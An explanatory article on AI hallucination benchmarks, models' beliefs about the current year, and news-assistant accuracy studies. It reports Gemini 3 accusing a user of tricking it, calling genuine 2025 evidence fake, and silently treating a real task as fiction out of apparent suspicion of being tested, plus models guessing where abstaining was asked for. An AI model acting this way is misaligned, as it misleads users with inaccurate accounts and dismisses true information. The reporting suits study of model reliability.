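The paper calls the net score the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained or gave a partial answer.

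Suppose two models, Guesser and Abstainer, each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. They differ only in what they do with the other 40.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 60 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 36/40 = 90% | 24 |
| Abstainer | 60 | 6 | 34 | 60% | 6/40 = 15% | 54 |

The two would have the same score in an accuracy table. Guesser gave 96 answers, of which 36 (37.5%) were wrong, so its 90% is not the share of its answers that are false.

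The hallucination rate can also rise when a model makes no extra errors, which matters for comparing model generations. Suppose Abstainer learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline. It now has 80 right, 6 wrong and 14 declined, so its hallucination rate doubles from 15% (6/40) to 30% (6/20). For a model that is gaining knowledge, the share of all questions answered wrongly is often more informative.

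### GPT-5.5 in April 2026

A model that refused every question would get a net score of zero. When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored higher than that. The best was Claude 4.1 Opus, with 4.8.

By 24 April 2026 scores had risen a good deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but only third on net score, at 20. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, which is 37/43, or about 86%. (Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 83% to 89%.) It abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 6% of the questions, although according to its prompt, admitting ignorance was better than being wrong.

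Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33. Its accuracy was no higher than 56%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 24% of the questions. GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly but also gave many more wrong answers.

A low hallucination rate can mislead too, because a model that seldom guesses may still fail to answer most questions correctly. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate in April, 17%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy was at most about 32%.

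### Do newer models know more or abstain more?

Anthropic's recent models have improved mainly by answering more questions correctly. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a net score of 40, seven points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and attributed the lead primarily to accuracy. Claude Opus 5 later had a hallucination rate of 50%, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributed to a greater tendency to answer when uncertain.

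The hallucination rate can exaggerate a change, as it does for Claude Fable 5.1. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% of all questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. Its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, while wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The increase in wrong answers cancelled out the gain in accuracy, leaving the net score level at about 43. But much of the nine-point rise in the hallucination rate comes from dividing by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which was smaller for Fable 5.1.

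In the same figures, Fable 5 scores 43, three points higher than in June. Differences of a few points between scores months apart may therefore come from a rerun or a change in grading, and don't deserve much weight.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed even more often than the earlier GPT-5.5, with a hallucination rate of 92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A lower rate with no loss of accuracy is stronger evidence of better calibration than a lower rate alone, because a model can always lower its rate by refusing more questions, including ones it would have answered correctly.

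In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones, added new ones and changed the grading model. Most models score lower on the new version, and scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

On 6 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate was about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

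The following table collects the models for which the published figures allow the full calculation. The last column includes partially correct answers.

| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Abstained or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, v1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, v1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5, v1 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5, v1 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 13% |
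| Claude Fable 5.1, v1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 9% |

Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus did a year earlier because it lacks the answer much less often. When it does lack the answer, it is, if anything, slightly more likely to make one up. The scores probably understate the improvement, because the new version of the test leaves out the easiest questions.

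Gemini 4 is the clearest case of abstention. Its net score was no higher than 64, the third-best on the list, so with a 4% hallucination rate its accuracy can't exceed about 66%. It answers fewer of these questions correctly than Fable 5.2, but it almost never guesses. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, although its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion weights. Jackson and colleagues had already found that larger open models are more accurate but don't consistently hallucinate less, so knowing facts and recognising their absence seem to be partly separate abilities.

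Some of the answers counted in the Fable scores may come from another Claude model, because Artificial Analysis ran the Fable models with a fallback that takes over requests flagged by a safety filter. For Fable 5.1, the fallback produced about 4% of the output across the company's main set of tests.

Developers also have a reason to care about the result, because the test is part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In this combined score, accuracy on the test's questions has a weight of 10%, and the share of unknown answers on which the model doesn't hallucinate has a weight of 5%. A model that knows half the answers and declines to answer the rest gets 5 points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating. If it guessed at the rest and one guess in five was right, it would get 6 points for accuracy and none for not hallucinating. This comes close to what Kalai and colleagues asked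 for, a penalty for guessing in a benchmark on which developers already compete. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still guessed, so the penalty is evidently not enough to prevent guessing.

### Hard questions and everyday ones

The hallucination rate covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and Artificial Analysis selects questions that models tend to fail. Fable 5.2's rate of 57% therefore doesn't mean that anything near 57% of what it writes is false.

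Suppose someone asks a model 100 everyday questions, such as how long to boil an egg or what a mortgage is, and it can answer 98 correctly. If it makes up an answer 57% of the time when it lacks the correct one, the person gets about one false answer in 100. The same rate produces 12 false answers in 100 on the test. The everyday figures are invented, and the assumption that the 57% rate would carry over from the test is shaky. Jackson and colleagues warn against generalising their reliability categories to questions of different difficulty. A model might detect that it lacks information about an obscure court case more easily than it detects a small gap in a familiar subject, as happened with the familiar names in Anthropic's experiments.

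Other features of ordinary use make errors more likely than on the test. A chatbot's answer often contains dozens of claims over several paragraphs, any of which may be wrong, whereas the test asks for a single date, name or number. Users seldom tell a chatbot that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one. People who ask about their own medical condition or employment contract may be asking the kind of specialised question on which the model is weak.

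Anthropic's factual test of its own models doesn't allow lookups either, so neither test gives an error rate for ordinary use. Estimating that rate would require sampling real conversations in which the model had its usual search tools, then checking every factual claim in its replies. A model with a hallucination rate above 50% on AA-Omniscience could have an error rate of a few per cent in such a sample without the two figures conflicting.

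### Grading and the choice of questions

Automatic grading introduces some errors. In their published instructions, Jackson and colleagues tell the grader to accept "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but to mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28. They also tell it to mark "1.5" as incorrect for a feature that first appeared in version 1.5.0 of NumPy, a Python library, so a few answers counted as hallucinations are only missing a digit. The researchers chose their original grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. These errors affect all models and probably don't change the ranking much, but they make small differences less meaningful.

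The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-5's wording could favour OpenAI's models, although GPT-5.5's results don't suggest that this helped it abstain.

Developers might train on any fixed set of test questions, deliberately or by accident. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and publishes a sample. Across 86 models, the average net score on the public questions was 0.2 points lower than on the private ones. Training on the public questions should have raised the score on them, so there is no sign of this yet.

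### What an error costs an agent

The net score takes off one point for every error, regardless of how much harm the error would do, and a heavier penalty can change which model ranks first. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2's December result would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 points. Gemini 4 Argon would beat that if it got just half the questions right. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score −29, lower than a model that declined every question. Fable 5.2 might decline more questions if the prompt stated the heavier penalty, but the test doesn't measure this.

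An agent with tools can look up the heating value of coal coke if it recognises that it doesn't know it, but an agent that is confident the answer is 28.0 has no reason to search. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit work with tools. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

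They also argue that an agent needs knowledge of its own, because it has to understand the acronyms and context in a request before it can search for the right thing. A model that has never come across PGGB may search for the wrong organisation and then report accurately on what it found. The test can't detect this mistake because it stops at the first answer. It also doesn't show whether a model that says it needs a tool would use one.

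## Which year a model thinks it is: Gemini 3 and the Stanford study

The questions in AA-Omniscience rarely depend on today's date, but many everyday questions do, such as who runs a company or when the next election is. To answer these, a model has to allow for the possibility that what it learned in training may be out of date. A model that assumes it is still the year its training data ended is less likely to look for newer information. It may even reject newer information from a user, as Google's Gemini 3 did in November 2025.

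### An argument about 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. He told the model the date, and it replied that the year was 2024. Its pretraining data included nothing after 2024, according to BusinessGhana. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results from 2025. The model replied that they were all fake, cited small details in the thumbnails as signs that AI had generated them, and accused him of trying to trick it.

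Karpathy eventually noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With search on, the model looked up the headlines and found that they were true. "You were right about everything. My internal clock was wrong," it wrote, and it apologised for "gaslighting" Karpathy. It also remarked on other news it had found, including Nvidia's market value of $4.54 trillion.

This "internal clock" was only a guess based on the model's training data and perhaps its instructions. *Gemini 3 Pro is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes an account in which Karpathy suspected that Google had given an earlier version a "stale system prompt", meaning out-of-date standing instructions. If those instructions gave an old date, the model was putting the developer's information ahead of the user's, which is usually what developers want.

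Without search, the model's only evidence about 2025 came from the person it was arguing with. People can fake articles and screenshots, so some doubt was reasonable. But the model also described signs of forgery in genuine pictures, and by OpenAI's definition those descriptions were hallucinations. It could have answered, accurately and without any tool, that its training data ended in 2024 and that it couldn't determine how long ago that was.

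### When search is on

This was one conversation with a pre-release version, and switching on search ended the dispute. Other users have reported that Gemini 3 doubted the date even when its instructions stated it correctly. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, described one such case in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. Blair asked the model to edit an issue of the newsletter, with a system prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. According to the summary of its reasoning that Google shows users, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", partly because it did not recognise GPT-5 as a real model. It then returned the edits without mentioning this.

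In February 2026, another user, who switches between several AI models at work, posted excerpts from Gemini 3's reasoning with search on and the correct date in the prompt. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But its reasoning called the search results "red flags" because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, and suggested they came from satire or an alternate reality. When the user asked which language models were at the frontier, it treated real models in the search results as speculation. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong or someone was testing it, then assumed the user wanted a forecast written as if it were news.

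This is one user's account, with examples picked because they were strange, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. The user also wrote that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it used a lot of time and tokens. Still, the question about surprising events shows how an error could occur. If a model treats a question like this as a request for a forecast, it may invent plausible events that the person asking will read as news.

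The same model can also get the date right in one product and wrong in another. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date on Google's consumer website but was a year behind in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user explained that the consumer version has search and other tools. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes using Gemini as a coding agent, where it offered to add references to a website. Every link it added was dead, and its replies included reasons for treating 2026 as the future. The consumer version gave the same user several current, working links. It isn't clear that the mistake about the year caused the invented links, since the coding agent may not have searched.

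### Where Gemini's disbelief comes from

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) has since measured what it calls "date confusion" and looked for its cause. The test uses 800 prompts that ask Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model then checks whether Gemini expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026.

The researchers suspected supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an early step of post-training that trains a model to imitate example responses. They fine-tuned several copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, using responses from a different source for each copy. The prompts came from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show date confusion. The copy trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion. The confusion did not persist in the copies trained on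 Olmo's original responses or on responses from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Because the copies had the same pretraining and prompts, the difference must have come largely from the responses.

For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's response, Olmo's or both mentioned a date. Training a model on Gemini's responses to these prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest was enough to produce date confusion. Doing the reverse prevented it. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and used Gemini's responses to the rest, the confusion hardly changed. They suggest that doubting the date fits with the rest of Gemini's behaviour closely enough that a model trained on the remaining responses learns it anyway. For developers, this means that replacing bad examples with good ones can help where only removing them may not.

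These experiments explain how one Gemini model passes the habit on to another, but not how the first one acquired it. *Gemini 3 Pro is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports Blair's guess that Google trained the model too heavily on test-like tasks, so it came to expect tests everywhere. Other models may have the habit too. A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and found that it disbelieved dates, but not much more than the Chinese model Qwen did.

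### Two ways to find a model's year

Karpathy argued with Gemini 3 about a year that it stated outright. A model's choice of words can also imply a year. Someone who writes "In 2024 there was an election" is probably writing after it, and someone who writes "In 2024 there will be an election" is writing before it. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University used this difference to compare the year that a model's grammar implies with the year it gives when asked. Their study is van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*

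To find the implied year, they give the model the words "In 1950 there", then "In 1951 there", and so on, and record the probabilities for the next word. The implied year is the first year y for which

P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

Suppose a model gives the past forms 60% and the others 35% after "In 2022 there", but 40% and 55% after "In 2023 there". Its implied year, which the paper calls the associative current year, is 2023. On average, the tested models gave these five verbs more than 90% of the probability, so the test misses little.

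The researchers call the year a model states its "declarative current year". To find it, they use ten prompts that ask for the current year, such as a request to write a story about the current year, starting with the year. They average the answers and round to the nearest year.

The Stanford study measured the implied year in 13 base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, and compared it with each model's training cutoff. The implied year was off by 0.85 years on average, or about ten months. An earlier method, which looks for the month whose text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. The implied year was too early for eight models, exactly right for four and too late for one. The tendency to be too early makes sense if the training text contains little about the last months before a cutoff.

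A version of the test that used months was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.75 years, but it put OLMo2-7B's date in January 2029, five years after the model's cutoff.

The implied year seems to depend on which tense a model associates with a written year, not on knowledge of when things happened. The researchers also tried prompts that named an event instead of a year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, after the models' 2023 cutoff, but the models still preferred the past tense.

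Asking for recent facts didn't recover the year either. The researchers asked two sizes of the open model OLMo2 about 18 things that change over time, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics or the latest winner of a Nobel Prize. The base versions gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time, a real but older answer 81% of the time, and a made-up answer 15% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models declined 54% of the questions and made up 5% of the answers. A model can therefore be well behind its own cutoff on a particular fact, even if its verb tenses are nearly up to date.

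### Where the two years come from

OLMo2 is useful for this kind of study because its training data is public. It is pretrained in two stages, first on a large general collection of text and then on a smaller, better one. The researchers counted how often phrases such as "In 2021 there was" and "In 2021 there will" occur in samples of each collection. By that count alone, the text's implied year was 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The models' implied year also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 for the version with 1 billion weights and from 2022 to 2024 for the version with 7 billion.

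The smaller OLMo2 gave a consistent year only after fine-tuning. Before that, its answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts. Afterwards it answered 2023 to every prompt that produced a year. To test whether this came from the fine-tuning examples, the researchers deleted every example that contained a number of 1000 or more and trained the model again. It then answered 2021, again without variation. They also trained other copies on examples with every year shifted by a fixed amount, and a copy trained on years moved forward by 200 answered 2223.

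Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach the model to answer the question consistently, with an answer that depends largely on the years in the examples. A developer who reuses old examples could easily end up with a model that states an old year.

For the tense test, the researchers also ran OLMo2-7B on pairs of sentences with different years and looked for a single direction in its internal activity that carried the tense. They found one at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Copying the value along this direction from one sentence to the other usually changed the tense to match. Using a random direction gave the right tense in only 14% of pairs, the share in which the tense should have stayed the same anyway.

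To study the stated year, van Adrichem and colleagues disabled small parts of the model while asking for the date in four ways, from "What is the date today?" to "Current year:". The parts that affected the answer changed with the wording. Often the most influential position was the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time. They conclude that the model has no consistent mechanism for stating the year. Failing to find a mechanism is weaker evidence than finding one, but the model evidently doesn't produce the stated year in the same way it chooses the tense.

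### Attempts to change the year

If a model had a single representation of the current year, changing it in one place should change it everywhere. The researchers tried three methods on versions of the smaller OLMo2.

The simplest was a system prompt that said "The current year is" followed by a target year. They tried every year from 1900 to 2250. A version that had seen such a prompt during fine-tuning stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched the target only 1.7% of the time. Whatever year the prompt gave, the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030. A version without that preparation stated the target year only 50.7% of the time, so a model also has to learn to use the date it is given.

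The second method was fine-tuning on shifted years. The third was editing a small part of the weights directly, with one edit aimed at the stated year and another at the implied year. The table below gives results for three of the eight target years, showing the stated year before the slash and the implied year after it.

| Method | Target 1988 | Target 2041 | Target 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, after preparation | 1988 / 2022 | 2041 / 2024 | 2223 / 2023 |
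| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2041 / 2040 | 2223 / 2022 |
| Edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 / 2023 | 2041 / 2020 | 2223 / 2020 |
| Edit aimed at the implied year | 2023 / 1988 | 2023 / 2041 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning made the implied year match the target exactly for only one of the eight targets, 2029, though it came close for 2041. For targets much earlier or later, the implied year fell back to around 2020. Each edit changed the year it was designed to change and left the other almost unchanged.

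A model with 1 billion weights is tiny, so the researchers repeated the prompting test on larger open models.

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Implied year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The best result for the implied year, 53.3%, came from one of the two largest models, but results did not improve steadily with size. Qwen3.5-2B scored 36.2%, far better than the 9B version. The headline figure of 1.7% doesn't apply to every model, and the result may not hold for the largest commercial models, which have many more weights and much more post-training.

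The test is also narrow. Writing "was" where "will" would fit the stated date is a small mistake, and the study doesn't show that models that make it give users worse answers. Most of the target dates were decades or centuries from the training cutoff, whereas a real product usually needs to move the year forward by only one or two.

Google DeepMind's experiment is evidence against explaining Gemini's behaviour simply as the implied year overriding the date in the prompt. The implied year comes from pretraining and survives fine-tuning, whereas the disbelief disappeared when the same pretrained Gemini learned from other models' responses. Pretraining may well lead a model to treat 2026 as unlikely, but whether the model treats a document from 2026 as fiction seems to depend more on the examples it has learned to imitate.

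### What models know and what they say they know

A model that knows the date still has to judge which other facts it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts cover monthly figures such as inflation and unemployment, share prices of 50 large companies, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve.

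Qian and colleagues were interested in backtesting, which means checking a forecasting method against past data. An investor might ask a model to "predict" inflation for June 2023 and compare the answer with the true figure. The comparison is useless if the model already learned that figure in training. Investors therefore rely on the developer's stated cutoff, ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as if it were an earlier date. Qian and colleagues tested all three safeguards.

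For each fact, a model first chose among three or four possible values. In a separate prompt, it chose a value and marked it as known or guessed. Many monthly figures barely change, so repeating last month's value would often give the right answer. The researchers excluded those cases from the accuracy score, leaving 1,340 facts on which random guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

| Model | Right answers | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it denied knowing |
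|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

Every model in the table was right more often when it claimed to know, so the claims carry some information. But GPT-5 denied knowing many things it could answer. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "guessed" the correct $55.51. The small Qwen model claimed to know most of the facts but did little better than chance.

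GPT-5's denials aren't necessarily mistakes. The prompt sets no confidence threshold for claiming to know something. If the threshold were 0.75, a model with 61% confidence should abstain. Choosing a figure from a list is also easier than producing it unaided. The result is more serious for backtesting, where even partial recall of a price can make a forecast look better than it is.

Developers' stated cutoffs did not always match the results either. GPT-5's accuracy and its claims to know the facts both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on these facts fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021. It kept claiming to know them for another seven quarters, until early 2023. These dates depend partly on the researchers' thresholds. With a different threshold, the gap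 between the drop in accuracy and the drop in claims grew from one quarter to six for GPT-4o, while Llama's stayed at six or seven.

An agent that decides whether to search based on its own estimate of what it knows could search too often or too rarely. GPT-5 would look up many figures it could have given without searching, which wastes a little time. Llama would skip searches for figures from 2022 that it no longer had, which could lead to false answers.

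The researchers then added a past date to the prediction request. For inflation in June 2023, the prompt told the model to answer as if it were 31 May 2023. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, with no change in accuracy. DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46%, but its accuracy also stayed about the same. When told that it was the end of December 2020, GPT-5 again denied knowing Intel's January price and "predicted" $55.51.

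The date in the prompt mostly changed how the models described their answers, which resembles the Stanford result. But the task differs from ordinary use because these models had to behave as though they lacked information that was in their weights. An agent with a real date in its prompt has to allow for events that its weights don't contain. A model that fails at the first task won't necessarily fail at the second.

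### When the year is part of the question

A year in the prompt can also change which fact a model retrieves. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct endings, but "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should end with Real Madrid, and with 2020 it should end with Juventus. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies how four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights use the year to select the answer.

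They took pairs of questions that were identical except for the year and kept only those that the model answered correctly both times. Then they blocked information about the year from reaching different parts of the sentence and measured how much less likely the right answer became. They found that the year affected the answer by two routes.

One way the year affects the answer is through the subject's name. In the early and middle layers, the model's internal representation at the tokens for "Cristiano Ronaldo" becomes specific to the year. When the researchers copied this representation from the 2010 question into the 2020 question, Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while the probabilities of his other clubs hardly changed. A general "2010" signal, estimated from other people and organisations, produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the model seems to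 adjust what it retrieves about Ronaldo in particular.

In the other route, information about the year moves directly to the last word of the question from the middle layers onward, bypassing the name. Later layers then use it to favor the right club. The model uses both routes for most questions, and the balance depends partly on what the question asks about the subject.

This fits the finding that telling GPT-5 to assume an earlier date barely affected its accuracy. The inflation questions already specified a month, and that month probably determined which figure the model retrieved, with or without the instruction "Assume that today is May 31, 2023". In the Ronaldo example, what is being asked depends on the year.

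Niwa and colleagues used only facts from 2010 to 2020 and kept only cases where the model already had the right answers, so the study doesn't show that a date can update what a model knows. A year can help a model choose between two clubs it has read about, but it can't supply the name of a club that a player joined after the training cutoff. The researchers also put the year at the start of the question, so their results may not apply to a date in a system prompt that the question never mentions.

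### What today's date in the prompt achieves

In December 2026, a user might ask a model with a training cutoff of January 2025 who won the latest Nobel Peace Prize. If the model isn't given the date, it may assume it is still early 2025 and name the 2024 winner or an older one. If it is given the date, it can work out that it needs the 2026 winner and search for that year's prize. If it has no search tool, it can say that the prize is too recent for its training data.

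Google recommends prompt lines of this kind for Gemini 3 Flash. In Tabbit's copy, they instruct the model to use the supplied date in its search queries, and state that the year is 2026 and that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. Including the cutoff is sensible because the models in the financial test were often wrong about theirs, and the two dates together show how much time has passed since then.

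The date doesn't add any facts to the weights, so the model still needs a search or a document to find the winner. Cheng and colleagues' timestamp experiment showed that the date doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to search, either. The small models that the Stanford researchers tested also kept most of the learned link between years and tenses when given the date.

Stating the date also doesn't ensure that the model will rely on what it finds. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that when the supplied context contradicts real-world facts, the model may fall back on its training data. Its example is a prompt stating that crabs are fictional. Relying on the training data would usually be right in that case, but true news from after the cutoff can also appear to contradict what the model learned in training. The guide recommends explicitly telling the model to treat the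 supplied text as its only source of information. That could help with a trusted document, but it would be risky with open web results, because the model would then rely on false pages too.

In the February 2026 conversations, Gemini 3 had the date and access to search but still treated the search results as fictional. A developer can't fully correct this by adding another line to the prompt. Google DeepMind's results suggest changing the fine-tuning examples instead, since replacing 734 of 10,000 responses was enough to prevent the disbelief in its experiment.

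## What live search corrects: news assistants tested by public broadcasters

On 30 May 2025, after Leo XIV had succeeded Francis, the Dutch public broadcaster NOS asked Microsoft's Copilot who the Pope was. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added, on the next line, that he had died on 21 April. It linked both statements to the Dutch Wikipedia page about Francis.

Copilot almost certainly found the date of death by searching, because Francis had died less than six weeks earlier. It therefore had information that contradicted its claim that Francis was still pope, but it made the claim anyway. The claim may have come from the model's weights or from an outdated part of a page, but it is impossible to tell which without the trace.

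This answer is one of 2,709 that journalists graded for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

### The 2025 study

Twenty-two public media organisations in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants that can search the web: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, and the broadcasters didn't choose them to be difficult. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

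In all, 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with significant problems. The "Facts" column leaves out misquotations, which the journalists graded separately.

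| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst total but the fewest factual problems. Its total was high mainly because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, which counted as a significant sourcing problem. Gemini also misquoted people more often than the others did, and with misquotations included, all four assistants had accuracy problems in 18–22% of their answers. The 20% figure is therefore a better guide than the 45% figure to the share of answers that were false.

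The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. It often wrote phrases such as "according to Radio France" with no link to Radio France, and BBC/EBU suggest that it did so because the questions asked for that broadcaster's reporting. But the other three assistants received the same request and rarely named a broadcaster without linking to it.

Outdated facts were among the most common errors. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, was told that Olaf Scholz was chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the parliamentary election, Copilot described the 2024 election instead of the one held the previous month.

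### Newer tests

The BBC had run a smaller study of the same assistants in December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the 2025 one. Developers have since replaced the models behind these products, so the 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test from 9 to 22 February 2026, described in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Each day they took new articles from six BBC News services (English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) and had a model turn them into five-option multiple-choice questions. One question was which city would host the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Six chatbots, all with search turned on, answered 2,100 such questions.

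Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0%, but Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead means little. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 11–13% for the best systems and by 16–17% on average.

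A benchmark from the company Forum AI gives a less favourable picture. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of 12,542 answers from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Bloomberg Government covered the benchmark in May 2026 in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*.

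The two tests ranked the chatbots very differently. They probably covered different versions of the products, and they measured different things. Suzgun and colleagues asked for one fact at a time, whereas Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if any claim in it was false. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A chatbot could therefore do very well on the first test and badly on the second. Forum AI also used AI judges, which disagreed with its human experts 14% of the time. That is more than the best chatbot's 9% error rate, so the measured rate could be well off.

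Chatbots still gave outdated facts in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, which matters when people ask about their rights or benefits.

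### Where a search can go wrong

To answer a question using the web, an assistant has to decide whether to search, write a query, choose among the pages returned, read them, weigh them against what it learned in training, and write an answer with links. The broadcasters saw only the finished answers, so they could often only guess which step had failed.

Gemini also named Francis as pope in an answer to NOS. The answer had no links and suggested looking for articles about Francis on NOS's websites, so Gemini may not have searched. When NOS asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini answered and added that such a widely known fact didn't need a link to a recent article. BBC/EBU criticise this as overconfident, but a model can usually rely on its weights for EU membership because it changes so rarely, though it can't safely do so for the current holder of an office.

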